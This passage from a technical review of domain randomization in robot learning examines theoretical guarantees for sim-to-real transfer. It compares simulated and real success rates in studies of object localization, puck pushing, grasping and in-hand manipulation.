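Lemma 1 is useful only if some policy has a small loss in every world, and Chen and colleagues show that this can be impossible. In a simplified version of their example, a robot faces ten doors, and a different door leads to a reward in each of ten worlds. The robot has to choose at its first step and cannot come back. It cannot yet tell which world it is in, so averaged over the worlds it chooses wrongly 90% of the time and then earns nothing for the rest of the episode. This happens even though the inclusion claim is true and the training is perfect.

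To exclude such cases, they assume that mistakes are reversible, meaning that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second within D steps on average. They call this natural and point out that moving a robot arm from one position to another takes constant time. The assumption is less natural for a robot that can break the mug it is carrying or fall down a staircase. The theorems do not cover failures of that kind, which are a safety engineer's main interest.

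The policy also needs memory. Suppose one button gives a reward in world 1 and another gives it in world 2. A policy without memory presses the first button with some fixed probability, so in one of the two worlds it loses at least half of the reward, however long the episode lasts. A policy with memory can press the first button once and switch if it gets no reward, so it loses at most one step's reward in either world.

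Chen and colleagues build reference policies on this principle and then apply Lemma 1. In the table below, H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the largest possible loss is H.

| Simulated worlds | Upper bound on the optimality gap, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| M worlds, any two of which differ by at least δ somewhere (Theorem 1) | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
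| M worlds, possibly very similar (Theorem 2) | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many worlds (Theorem 4) | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν + Lε |

The condition in Theorem 1 means that for any two worlds there is a state and an action after which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ in total. The reference policy can therefore compare two candidate worlds at a time. It goes to the state where they differ most, tries the informative action many times, and discards the candidate that fits the results worse. After M − 1 comparisons only the real world should be left, and the policy acts optimally for the rest of the episode. The loss from these comparisons is proportional to M², and Lemma 1 multiplies it by another M. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* later tightened the bound so that it grows with the logarithm of the episode length instead of the logarithm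 cubed.

If some worlds are nearly identical, the reference policy may never identify which one it is in. In Theorem 2, it therefore acts as if it were in the most rewarding world that its observations have not yet contradicted. Lemma 1 only requires the strategy to exist, so nobody has to program either strategy into a robot, and the trained policy may behave quite differently.

In Theorem 2 the total loss grows roughly as √H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For any policy with memory, some set of M worlds, with some choice of the real one among them, makes the total loss at least about √(DMH).

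These theorems are about very long episodes. With ten worlds, D = 10 steps and a hidden constant of 1, the bound in Theorem 2 falls below H, the loss of a policy that earns no reward, only when an episode is longer than about 1.7 million steps. At 50 actions per second, that takes more than nine hours. For a grasp that lasts a few seconds, the theorem explains why memory helps but gives no useful bound on the loss.

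### Continuous ranges

Friction, mass and delay vary continuously, so a randomization distribution used in practice contains infinitely many worlds and the factor M would be infinite. Theorem 4 replaces M with 1/ν, where ν is the probability of drawing a world within a distance ε of the real one. L measures how quickly the trained policy's score changes between worlds near the real one, and d and N measure how complicated the set of worlds is.

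Suppose that C is again 0.02, there is one parameter, and performance hardly changes within a band around the real value covering a fifth of the range. The bound is then 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If the designer doubles the range, the band covers a tenth of it, and the bound rises to 0.2. With three parameters and a band covering a fifth of each range, ν is 0.008 and the bound is 2.5, which is useless. Doubling all three ranges would multiply that bound by eight. Widening the ranges may also raise C, because the reference policy has to work in the additional worlds.

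Practitioners widen their ranges to make it more likely that reality lies inside them. The theorem does not capture this benefit because it assumes that reality is already inside the range, so widening the range only weakens its guarantee.

Chen and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the worlds don't vary gradually. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 per press in every world. Button B gives less than 0.25 in all worlds except one, where it gives 1. With episodes of 100 steps, the example needs 405 worlds. Compared with pressing A, pressing B once to learn its reward loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 worlds, or more than 101 in total, and can gain at most 50 in the remaining world. The policy with the best average reward therefore never presses B. If the real world is the exceptional one, this policy gets only half of the achievable reward, even though it has memory and its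 training distribution includes the real world.

The same example shows a gap in Theorem 4, which requires that the trained policy's score change gradually near the real world. Suppose the worlds form a continuous range and B gives a high reward at only one point. The policy that always presses A scores the same everywhere, so the condition holds with L = 0, but at that point the policy still loses half of the reward. The published proof fails because it uses the real world's best score in place of each simulated world's own best score. Requiring the best achievable score to change gradually as well repairs the theorem and adds a second term like Lε to the bound.

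### Using real data to narrow the distribution

If the bound depends on how much probability lies near reality, measurements of the real system should improve it. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses one way to use such measurements. The engineer records transitions on the real robot, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and then fits a normal distribution over the simulator parameters. The fitted mean and spread are those that make the recorded transitions most probable when the simulators' predictions are averaged over the distribution. The policy is then trained in simulators drawn from the fitted distribution.

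The main theorem is that, as the data grow, the mean converges on the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. Besides inclusion, the most important premise is that the data can identify the true parameters. (Others are technical, for example that every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution that the fit considers, which the paper later relaxes.)

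Fitting the distribution to data would remove most of the penalty in Lemma 1. With enough data, the fitted distribution puts more than half of its probability within any chosen distance of the real world. In a finite set of a hundred worlds, the real one would then have a probability of at least a half instead of 1%. Dividing C = 0.02 by a half gives a bound of 0.04, compared with 2 for the uniform distribution. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

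Identification can fail in ordinary cases. Under the usual friction law, a freely sliding puck slows at a rate that depends on its friction but not its mass. Recordings of sliding pucks therefore determine the friction but not the mass, no matter how many there are. The paper proves that in such cases the fit approaches a set of distributions that all explain the data equally well. A policy trained on the wrong distribution in this set might succeed at pushing but fail at lifting.

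The paper also considers a real world that matches no setting of the simulator. The fit still converges to whichever distribution best predicts the recorded transitions. Suppose the real table slopes slightly, the simulator only has level tables, and all the recorded slides went downhill. The fit will then underestimate the friction. More data makes this wrong estimate more stable, and convergence doesn't reveal the error.

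Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove how fast such a method improves for a simpler class of systems. The next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus random noise, and the cost is the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The engineer runs N experiments, estimates the system from them, and works out a region that probably contains the true system. The paper compares three ways of designing a controller. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimizes the largest loss over the region, as in the alternative to averaging described above. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the region.

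Their one-dimensional example shows why a designer would hedge. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, but the experiments give an estimate of 1.01. The controller that is optimal for the estimate subtracts 0.0424 from the factor, which leaves 1.0076 in reality, so the state still grows without limit. If the designer instead randomizes the factor between, say, 0.96 and 1.06, any controller that leaves even a small part of this range unstable has an infinite average cost. To avoid this, the controller must subtract about 0.06 or more, which also stabilises the real system.

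With enough data, the extra cost of the randomized controller over the best possible one is at most a constant times

tr(H F⁻¹) / N,

where F is a matrix that measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter and H is a matrix that measures how costly errors in the parameters are. Doubling the number of experiments halves the bound. No method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, and certainty equivalence achieves it too. Robust control also improves as 1/N, but with a larger proven bound.

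This rate depends on the distribution narrowing as data accumulate. For a distribution centred on the estimate, the bound contains a term proportional to the distribution's variance, so doubling the width quadruples that term. A fixed wide range would cause a loss in performance that more data could not eliminate.

The proof covers only very narrow distributions. In the one-dimensional example, the permitted width is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Fujinami and colleagues stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in their simulations domain randomization did well with far less data than the theory requires. Across 500 random repetitions on a system with three state variables, it found stabilising controllers from fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed, and later improved faster than robust control. They could not prove the advantage with little data because they could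 not rule out a controller that does well on average but very badly near the true system. The same difficulty produces the factor M in Lemma 1.

Fujinami and colleagues also assume that the true system belongs to the family. They describe robustness to models of the wrong form as "a key explanation for the empirical success of DR" in robotics but leave it to future work, so the theory up to this point does not address it.

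### When every simulator is wrong in the same way

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the real world lies inside the range of simulated worlds. It studies tasks in which the policy earns rewards but also incurs costs, for example by colliding with obstacles, and must keep its expected total cost within a fixed limit. The obvious way to combine this with domain randomization is to require that the average cost over the simulated worlds stays within the limit.

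They construct an example in which this fails although every simulator is almost right. In a version with illustrative numbers, a robot chooses once between two actions. Each action leads either to a busy state, where every later step brings one unit of reward and one unit of cost, or to an idle state with neither. In every simulator, action A leads to the busy state with a probability of 55% and action B with 50%, and the cost budget allows at most 55%. Training selects A, which earns more and just meets the limit. In reality both probabilities are 5 percentage points higher, so A exceeds the budget, while B would have met it. The example works for an arbitrarily small error, and drawing more simulators does not help because they all share the error.

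Their Lemma 4.1 gives an upper bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch.

The mismatch is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, averaged over the states and actions that the policy produces in simulation. L is the most that later costs can change per unit of change in the state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, because small errors can add up over about a hundred steps. Suppose each simulated step lands a millimetre from the real one, and a millimetre changes later costs by at most 0.01. The real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.99. For comparison, a cost of 1 at every step totals 100 after discounting.

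Unmodelled effects are part of the mismatch, so the lemma covers them. But the mismatch is unknown, since measuring it would take data from the real system. The method of As and colleagues replaces it with a quantity that a simulator can compute. At each training step, the computer simulates the same action from the same state in several other randomly drawn worlds and measures the variance of the predicted next states. It multiplies this variance by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost as a penalty, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which the predictions vary widely. If the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term for every state and action, a policy whose penalized cost is within the budget in simulation also meets the budget in reality.

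The SPiDR paper reports tests on two physical robots, with five separately trained policies for each setting. A small remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, over five trials. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow walking commands over ten trials, and it incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the cost budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. SPiDR also drove the car better, because the ordinary policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. A rival method, RAMU, followed the commands in only 12% of trials, but it was trained in a single nominal simulator without randomization.

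As and colleagues chose the weight λ partly by testing on the real robots. They recommend estimating its rough size in simulation, starting on the robot with the largest plausible value, and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, and they rely on the engineer's knowledge of how good the simulator is to choose that value. For the car, they ran values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65. The experiments show that suitable weights exist and reduce performance only slightly, but they are weaker evidence that someone could choose the weight without testing on the robot.

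The penalty's weakness is that the simulators can agree and all be wrong. Variation between their predictions measures how sensitive the next state is to the parameters that the designer randomized. If none of the simulators models the play in a gear, they will all predict nearly the same movement when the joint reverses, and the penalty will be small even though the predictions are wrong.

In one simulated experiment, they trained the race car in a simple model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, and tested it in a more detailed model that includes them. Widening the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomization safe. Of the four methods they compared, only SPiDR met the budget, although all its training simulators omitted the tyre forces. A plausible reason is that simulators tend to disagree more about fast or unstable motion,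 where omitted effects also do the most damage. In a simulated cart balancing a pole, for example, disagreement grew with the strength of the action and was highest near the upright position. This incidental protection would not extend to gear play at low speed.

As and colleagues deal with the problem in their theory by assuming that the mismatch is bounded. Reality's distribution over next states may differ from the average of the simulators' predictions by at most ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then prove that, with high probability,

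mismatch ≤ C₁ × variance + C₂ × ε + terms that shrink as the number of compared simulators grows.

An effect that all the simulators omit goes into the second term, and comparing more simulators does not reduce that term. One reply is to assume also that the predicted next states always vary by some minimum amount, for instance because of noise. The penalty is then never zero, and a large enough λ can cover ε too. In states where the simulators agree, the penalty is effectively a uniform safety margin. The reply is mathematically valid, but the required λ depends on ε, which no experiment inside the simulators can measure. If something happens in reality to which the simulators assign zero probability, ε is infinite.

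A uniform margin in its simplest form was not enough in practice. Training the race car with ordinary domain randomization and a stricter budget than the real one reduced the real cost. However, even a training budget of zero did not bring the real cost within the limit, because the training algorithm could not find a policy that satisfied such a strict constraint.

### A guarantee for policies that can stop

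Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, drop the assumption that the real world lies inside the range of simulated worlds and let the dynamics change in any way between training and use. Their theorem is about imitation, where a policy learns to copy an expert, rather than domain randomization, but it shows what can replace assumptions about the real world.

The learner gets two sets of recordings of the same expert. The set from the training environment includes the expert's actions, while the set from the environment where the policy will be used contains only the states the expert passed through. The learner produces a policy and a rule for stopping in the middle of an episode.

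Many candidate policies may fit the training recordings perfectly and still disagree elsewhere. Under the rule, the learner picks one to follow and a small group of others as validators, and the robot stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action. A small group is enough because of symmetry. If one draws 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool, all 100 are interchangeable, so the chance that the challenger alone is the first to disagree is at most 1%. Goel and colleagues extend this to a validator distribution that works whichever candidate is the challenger, including the unknown true expert.

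For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, the guarantee is that the policy rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new environment its cost up to the moment it stops is close to what the expert would have incurred by then. With equal numbers n of the two kinds of recording, both errors shrink roughly as √(log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If the total cost of an episode has a fixed limit, the errors don't grow with the episode's length.

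The basic theorem requires recordings of an expert acting in the real environment, which a team relying on simulation may not have. It also requires the expert to be one of the candidate policies, although an extension relaxes this. The theorem doesn't limit how often the robot stops once the dynamics have changed, so a robot that halts at the first step of every real episode satisfies the guarantee.

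## Experiments on locating, pushing and grasping objects

If the real world is like a sample from the simulated worlds, a policy's score on a physical robot should be one that could plausibly be drawn from its simulated scores. Readers can check this when a study reports both. Much of the best-known evidence dates from 2017 and 2018 and is out of date as a measure of what robots can do, but it is still useful here because several of the studies give simulated and real scores for the same system.

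### Locating objects in photographs

Tobin and colleagues trained a separate object-locating network for each of eight geometric shapes, including a cone, a cube and a hexagonal prism. They tested the networks on 480 real webcam photographs, 60 per shape. The shape was alone in a third of the photographs, near other objects in another third, and partly hidden by another object in the rest. They found the true positions by lining the shapes up with a grid on the tabletop.

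The networks' average error was about 1.5 centimetres on photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. Across the 24 combinations of shape and condition, the average error on photographs ranged from 0.6 to 3.2 centimetres, so even the best real result was worse than the typical simulated one. Tobin and colleagues describe this as over-fitting to the simulator. They had held out some simulated images to check that the networks weren't just memorising the training set, so the networks had learned regularities that held for simulated images in general but not for photographs.

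The 480 photographs don't completely rule out that the real table is a random draw from the randomization distribution. The camera stayed in one place for all of them, so they resemble many images from one world more than 480 independent draws, and that one world could be an unlucky draw. But if the average error over all simulated worlds is 0.5 centimetres, at most a third of the worlds can have an average error of 1.5 centimetres or more, and reaching that limit requires a network that makes no error in the other two thirds. If the simulated average is 0.3 centimetres, the limit is a fifth. For the real table to be a random draw, the errors would therefore need to follow a strange pattern. It is simpler to suppose that a photograph differs from every image the renderer can produce, and that the networks coped imperfectly with the difference.

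Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization and measured the error on real photographs again, in centimetres:

| Training | Shape alone | Other objects nearby | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise in the images | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera position | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects on the table | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

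Networks trained on images with only one object in each did almost as well as the others when the shape lay alone, but failed badly when other objects were present. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the images shared fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lights. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000.

The researchers then put the two most consistently accurate networks on a Fetch robot, an arm on a wheeled base, and used ordinary motion-planning software to carry out the grasp. The robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 increasingly cluttered scenes. In a second test, a network trained to find a can of Spam guided the robot to the can in 9 of 10 trials, although the other objects on the real table were food packages and those in simulation had been only geometric shapes.

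Two failures in 40 give a 95% upper limit of about 15% on the real failure rate, if the 40 scenes count as independent draws from the conditions of interest. One failure in ten gives a limit of about 39%. The first limit applies only to the two networks that Tobin and colleagues selected for their accuracy. Even so, the results are good evidence for the transfer claim. The robot could succeed with an error several times that in simulation because its gripper opens to about 10 centimetres, so being off by a centimetre often doesn't matter. The same error would have caused failures in a task such as inserting a plug.

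### Pushing a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, a robot arm pushes a puck, and an attempt succeeds if the puck ends within 7 centimetres of a random target. Many of the 95 randomized parameters had very wide ranges. The mass of each link of the arm varied from 0.25 to 4 times its default value, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5.

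Peng and colleagues compared four policies. The first had a recurrent memory, a part of the network that carries information from step to step. The second saw the current state plus the last eight states and actions. The third and fourth saw only the current state, and the fourth trained without randomization. Each policy ran 100 simulated episodes with random parameters.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Real attempts |
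|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The policy with memory is the strongest support for the sampling claim in this section, since its success rates in simulation (91%) and on the real robot (89%) are nearly the same. But the real rate comes from only 28 attempts, and three failures in 28 are compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 25%. The comparison also slightly favours the real robot, because a real attempt lasted 200 control steps and a simulated episode 100, which left the robot more time to correct a bad push.

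The two other randomized policies did 16 or 17 points worse in reality than in simulation. Either drop could be due to chance. A policy with a true success rate of 87% would succeed in 14 or fewer of 20 trials about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 83% would succeed in 8 or fewer of 12 about 13% of the time. If the drops are real, they fit the idea that memory evens out a policy's failure rate across worlds. The simulated average of a policy with memory would then be a good forecast for any world in the envelope, even one not drawn at random. On this reading, the match between 91% and 89% is evidence of an even failure rate, but only weak evidence that the real table was like a random draw from the simulated worlds.

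Peng and colleagues also fixed a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which made it more slippery and changed how it touched the table. The policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of attempts. The simulator had a friction setting for the puck but nothing that behaves like a bag of loose crisps, so the policy seems to have worked in a real setting outside the range of simulated ones.

It is unclear whether the unmodified robot lay within the range of simulated worlds. Peng and colleagues did little calibration, and when they sent identical commands to the real and simulated arms, the joints followed visibly different paths. The default simulation settings were therefore wrong, but another setting within the wide ranges might have matched the real arm.

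Holding a single kind of parameter fixed during training made the policy with memory fail more often in the real world. It succeeded in 5 of 17 real attempts when trained with a constant time between actions, 3 of 12 without simulated sensor noise, 13 of 27 with fixed friction, and 14 of 22 with fixed link masses. The two lowest success rates came from not randomizing delays and sensor errors, which a designer thinking about physics could easily forget to do.

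### Grasping in 2017 and 2018

Three studies from this period taught robots to pick up objects they had not met before.

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (Tobin, Biewald and colleagues, 2017) randomized the shapes of the objects. The team's program cut about 40,000 ordinary 3D models into convex pieces and joined up to 15 random pieces to make each new object. They generated a million scenes with these unrecognisable objects. A network trained on the scenes learned to propose grasps from depth images, in which each pixel records a distance.

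For *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 6.7 million simulated depth images to predict whether a proposed grasp would hold. The robot samples several hundred grasps and carries out the one with the highest predicted chance of holding.

In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to pick objects from a tray with one ordinary camera over the robot's shoulder. They compared three levels of visual randomization with their own method, in which a second network translates every image into the plain style of a single standard simulator. They trained this network on pairs of simulated images of the same scene, one randomized and one plain. On the real robot, the network translates the camera image, and the grasping policy receives both the translation and the original.

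| System | Simulated success | Real success | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained on random objects | 76% on new random objects, 89% on models of household objects | 80% | 30 |
| Dex-Net 2.0, ten new household objects | no comparable figure | 80% | 50 |
| Dex-Net 2.0 with a better search, 40 new objects | no comparable figure | 94% | 100 |
| James and colleagues, no randomization | 99% | 21% | 102 per robot |
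| Mild randomization | 98% | 37% | 102 per robot |
| Medium randomization | 98% | 35% | 102 per robot |
| Heavy randomization | 98% | 33% | 102 per robot |
| Translated images | 99% | 70% | 102 per robot |

The version of the planner that ran on the robot failed on 24% of new random objects in simulation and on 6 of 30 real objects, or 20%. The match is probably a coincidence and gives the sampling claim less support than it appears to, because the failures had different causes. The random objects were harder than household ones, judging by the 89% figure, and this raised the simulated failure rate. The real robot had problems that the simulator lacked, and these raised the real rate. Tobin and colleagues saw two kinds of failure only on the physical robot. Its depth camera could not read a translucent lid, and the planner mishandled a hammer, probably because every simulated object had the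 same density throughout.

Their simulated results also show that a planner may transfer well even when its training objects bear little resemblance to the objects it is tested on. With the full version of the method, a planner trained on a million random objects succeeded on 92% of household models, and one trained on a million realistic objects succeeded on 93%. With smaller training sets, realistic objects were clearly better.

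No sim-to-real drop can be computed for Dex-Net 2.0, because the simulated figure is the network's accuracy at predicting which grasps hold, while the robot's result is the success rate of the single best grasp per object. Mahler and colleagues report a simulated accuracy of 85.7% for the network trained on the whole dataset. Only about a fifth of the grasps in the training set held, so a network that always predicted failure would have scored about 79%. The weight of the real objects lay outside the simulated range. Every simulated object weighed one kilogram, and the real ones weighed less than 250 grams, the most the arm can carry. The robot still picked them up, possibly because the measure of a good grasp depended mostly on shape and friction. Its typical failures again involved the camera, which missed thin parts of objects, and collisions in narrow gaps that the network had classified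 as safe.

The experiments by James and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the sampling claim. After training with mild randomization, the policy failed in 2% of simulated attempts and 63% of real ones. At most about 3% of the simulated worlds can have a failure rate of 63% or more, because a larger share would raise the average above 2%. So if the real laboratory were a random draw from those worlds, a result this bad would occur at most about once in thirty tries. A small sample doesn't explain the gap, since even 102 attempts on one robot would give the real failure rate a standard error of only 5 percentage points, and the experiments used several robots.

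The three levels of randomization also have the same simulated score, so an engineer could not use that score to choose among them. In reality they differ by only 4 points, little more than noise. The translator, which gained only a point in simulation, roughly doubled real success. James and colleagues think it helps because the grasping policy no longer has to learn to ignore random textures while it learns to grasp. But the translator also introduces errors. Smudges in the translated image can look like a small object between the fingers, so the robot seldom detected an empty gripper or tried again.

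The policies trained on randomized images had learned something useful despite their low real scores. After 5,000 further grasps on real robots, about a day's work, they succeeded 77% to 85% of the time, and the version with translated images reached 91%. A policy trained on 580,000 real grasps, without simulation, succeeded 87% of the time.

### Grasping systems since late 2024

Roboticists now train with far more simulated data and far better images. In *DextrAH-RGB*, Singh, Allshire and colleagues (2024) trained an arm with a four-fingered hand to grasp objects using ordinary colour cameras, with no real data for the task. A "teacher" policy first learned using the object's position in the simulator, and a "student" policy then learned to imitate it from rendered images. The ranges of the physics parameters widened as the teacher improved, and the student trained with the widest ranges.

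The student was tested on 11 objects, each in five poses, and succeeded in 44 of 55 attempts with two cameras and 41 with one. An older system by some of the same people, which used a depth camera, had succeeded in 51 of 55, but under easier conditions, with the background cropped out of the images and sunlight blocked. In a longer test, the robot had to move 36 objects into a bin one after another. The colour-camera policies moved 73% to 77% of them and the older system 87%. Opening the blinds and letting sunlight into the cameras hardly changed the result, which supports randomizing the lighting.

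Singh and colleagues report simulated success only relative to the teacher. The student reached 89% of the teacher's performance with two cameras and 83% with one. On the real robot, the difference between the two was small and varied from test to test, and they conclude that errors from the transfer to reality far outweigh the advantage seen in simulation. They also repeated the imitation stage with the same teacher and different random seeds. The resulting students scored similarly in simulation but transferred differently to the robot. Singh and colleagues write that it is "currently very hard to predict" why some policies transfer better than others.

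Engineers often train several policies and deploy the one with the best score over randomized worlds, hoping that the ranking carries over to the real robot. They have less reason to expect this if policies with equal scores behave differently on the same robot, because the score is then missing something that matters there. Either the policies fail in different parts of the simulated range and the robot lies in one of those parts, or the robot lies outside the range.

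Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale in *GraspVLA*. Their system is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the bottle" and produces robot movements. It learned these movements from ten million simulated grasps of 10,680 objects, about a billion images in all, with random lights, camera positions, table heights and surfaces. Generating the data took 160 graphics processors ten days and cost around $5,000. The model also trained on real photographs from the internet, labelled with the locations of objects, so that it could recognise objects missing from the simulator. The training used no recordings of real robots.

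Deng and colleagues ran 300 trials on a real arm. Half used objects from the 240 categories in the simulated data, and half used categories that appeared only in the internet photographs, such as chargers and swimming goggles. The conditions included flashing disco lights, different tablecloths, extra objects and a table raised by 10 centimetres. The model succeeded in 140 of 150 trials with the first group and 135 of 150 with the second, or about 92% overall. A trial counted as a success if the robot lifted the right object within three attempts, so the 92% isn't comparable with the 80% from 2017, when the robot had one attempt.

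The same simulated data gave much worse results with other networks. When π0, a rival vision-language-action model, was trained on these data without its usual pre-training on real robots, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the first group and 37% with the second. How well a randomized dataset transfers therefore depends a good deal on the model trained on it.

Deng and colleagues also worked to bring the real setup within the simulated range. They put the real cameras at the centre of the range of simulated positions and placed test objects in an area the same size as the simulated one. The robot's standard fingers were too short to grip a bottle lying on its side, so they lengthened them by 2 centimetres both in the simulator and on the robot. In the tests, they varied only conditions that they had also varied in training, such as light and table height. The 92% result is good evidence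 for transfer within a range that they had matched to their laboratory, but much weaker evidence about conditions they had not thought of.

Of these two systems, only GraspVLA has a paired comparison of simulated and real success. Deng and colleagues trained the model on datasets of different sizes and tested each version on the real arm and in simulated scenes with the same cameras and table but new objects and materials. Both success rates rose with more data, and they conclude that simulation is an effective proxy for real performance. However, the simulated score levelled off while real performance was still improving, so past that point it no longer shows whether more training is helping on the robot. The gap between the two success rates shrank as the dataset grew, which suggests that sheer variety provides some of the transfer to the real world that the slogan promises.

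Some earlier failures, such as those with transparent objects, have become less common. AnyGrasp, a grasp detector that relies on a depth camera, picked up every common object in tests by Deng and colleagues but succeeded in only 10% of trials with transparent ones. GraspVLA, which uses colour images, succeeded in about 87%. However, the program that generated its simulated training grasps treated every object as rigid, so the model can grasp soft objects only if part of their shape happens to allow a firm grip. GraspVLA also takes about a fifth of a second to respond, which may be too slow for moving objects.

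More recent work extends this approach to more robots and tasks. *GraspGen-X* (Han, Chao and colleagues, 2026) randomized the gripper as well as the object. Its model trained on 395 million simulated grasps with computer-generated grippers, then worked on unseen real objects and grippers. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that pre-training a vision-language-action model on synthetic data alone could match pre-training on the strongest comparable collection of real robot data, and that the model handled several difficult real tasks without further training.

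Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also train only on synthetic data in *Sim2Real VLA*, but they propose a new method because, they write, policies trained this way "often fail to generalize reliably to the real world". *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics*, a 2026 survey, names contact and friction as the physics that simulators still reproduce poorly. *GraspIT* (2026), a dataset of grasps checked in simulation and linked to scans of real objects, has a problem similar to the 2017 planner's trouble with the hammer. It lists measured weights, simulated materials and better volume estimates among the improvements it still needs.

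## Experiments on robot hands that manipulate objects

A robot hand that turns an object over in its fingers lets go and regrasps it many times a minute, so errors in simulated contact have many more chances to cause a failure than when a gripper closes on an object once and holds it. The task also suits measurement, because a policy can keep going until it fails. OpenAI ran two studies of this kind, in 2018 and 2019. They are dated, like the early grasping studies, but they report simulated and real scores for the same policies.

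### Turning a block in 2018

Andrychowicz and colleagues used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints moved by tendons. A block starts on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to a random target orientation. When the block comes within about 23 degrees of the target, a new target appears. The trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends more than 80 seconds on one target, or reaches 50 targets. The score, called "consecutive rotations", is the number of targets reached.

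At the start of each simulated episode, the computer multiplied the block's size by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, the masses of the block and the hand's links by 0.5 to 1.5, joint damping by 0.3 to 3, and motor strength by 0.75 to 1.5. It also varied gravity slightly, and friction within the range described earlier. The team then added rough models of effects that the physics engine lacked, which gave them parameters they could randomize for those effects too. Tendons had slack, each motor had a 50% chance of acting 80 milliseconds late for the whole episode, tracking markers on the fingertips sometimes froze, and small random forces pushed the block.

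The team also reduced what the simulator had to model accurately. The policy did not use the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips, because their readings depend on air pressure, temperature and the exact shape of the contact. It used the positions of the fingertips and the block, which a motion-capture system measures well. Jakobi similarly advised in 1997 that the controller should rely only on what the simulator models properly.

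Randomization increased the simulated experience the policy needed to learn the task from about three years to about 100 years, which took 50 hours on the team's computers. The team then tested each policy in 100 trials in simulation and 10 on the robot.

| Task | Simulated mean | Simulated median | Real mean | Real median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked by markers | 43.4 | 50 | 18.8 | 13 |
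| Block, with one wrist joint locked | 44.2 | 50 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Block, located by cameras | 30.0 | 33 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Eight-sided prism | 29.0 | 30 | 7.8 | 5 |

Because a trial stops at 50 rotations, these averages don't show clearly how reliable a policy is. A failure rate per rotation is easier to compare. The ten real trials with the marker-tracked block lasted 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 rotations. One trial reached the limit and the other nine ended in failure, so the policy failed in 9 of 197 attempted rotations, or 4.6%.

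In simulation, a median of 50 means that at least half of the trials had no failure. If every rotation has the same chance q of failing, then (1 − q)^50 is at least 0.5, so q is at most about 1.4%. The simulated mean of 43.4 is more informative because it gives an estimate of q, about 0.6%, and not just an upper bound. By this estimate, the real hand failed about eight times as often per rotation as the simulated one.

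A constant rate is a simplification, but it fits these trials quite well. It predicts standard deviations of 13.6 rotations among the simulated trials and 15.8 among the real ones, compared with reported values of 13.8 and 17.1.

### Removing parts of the randomization

To find out which randomizations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained four more policies, each without some or all of them. They ran all five on the same hand and alternated between them, in case the hand changed during the experiment.

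| Training | Real median | Real mean | Real failures per rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 | 18.8 | 4.6% |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 | 15.1 | 6% |
| No randomized physics parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 22% |
| No added effects, such as delays and slack | 2 | 3.5 | 22% |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 48% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and motion capture has very little noise anyway. When cameras located the block instead, leaving out observation noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

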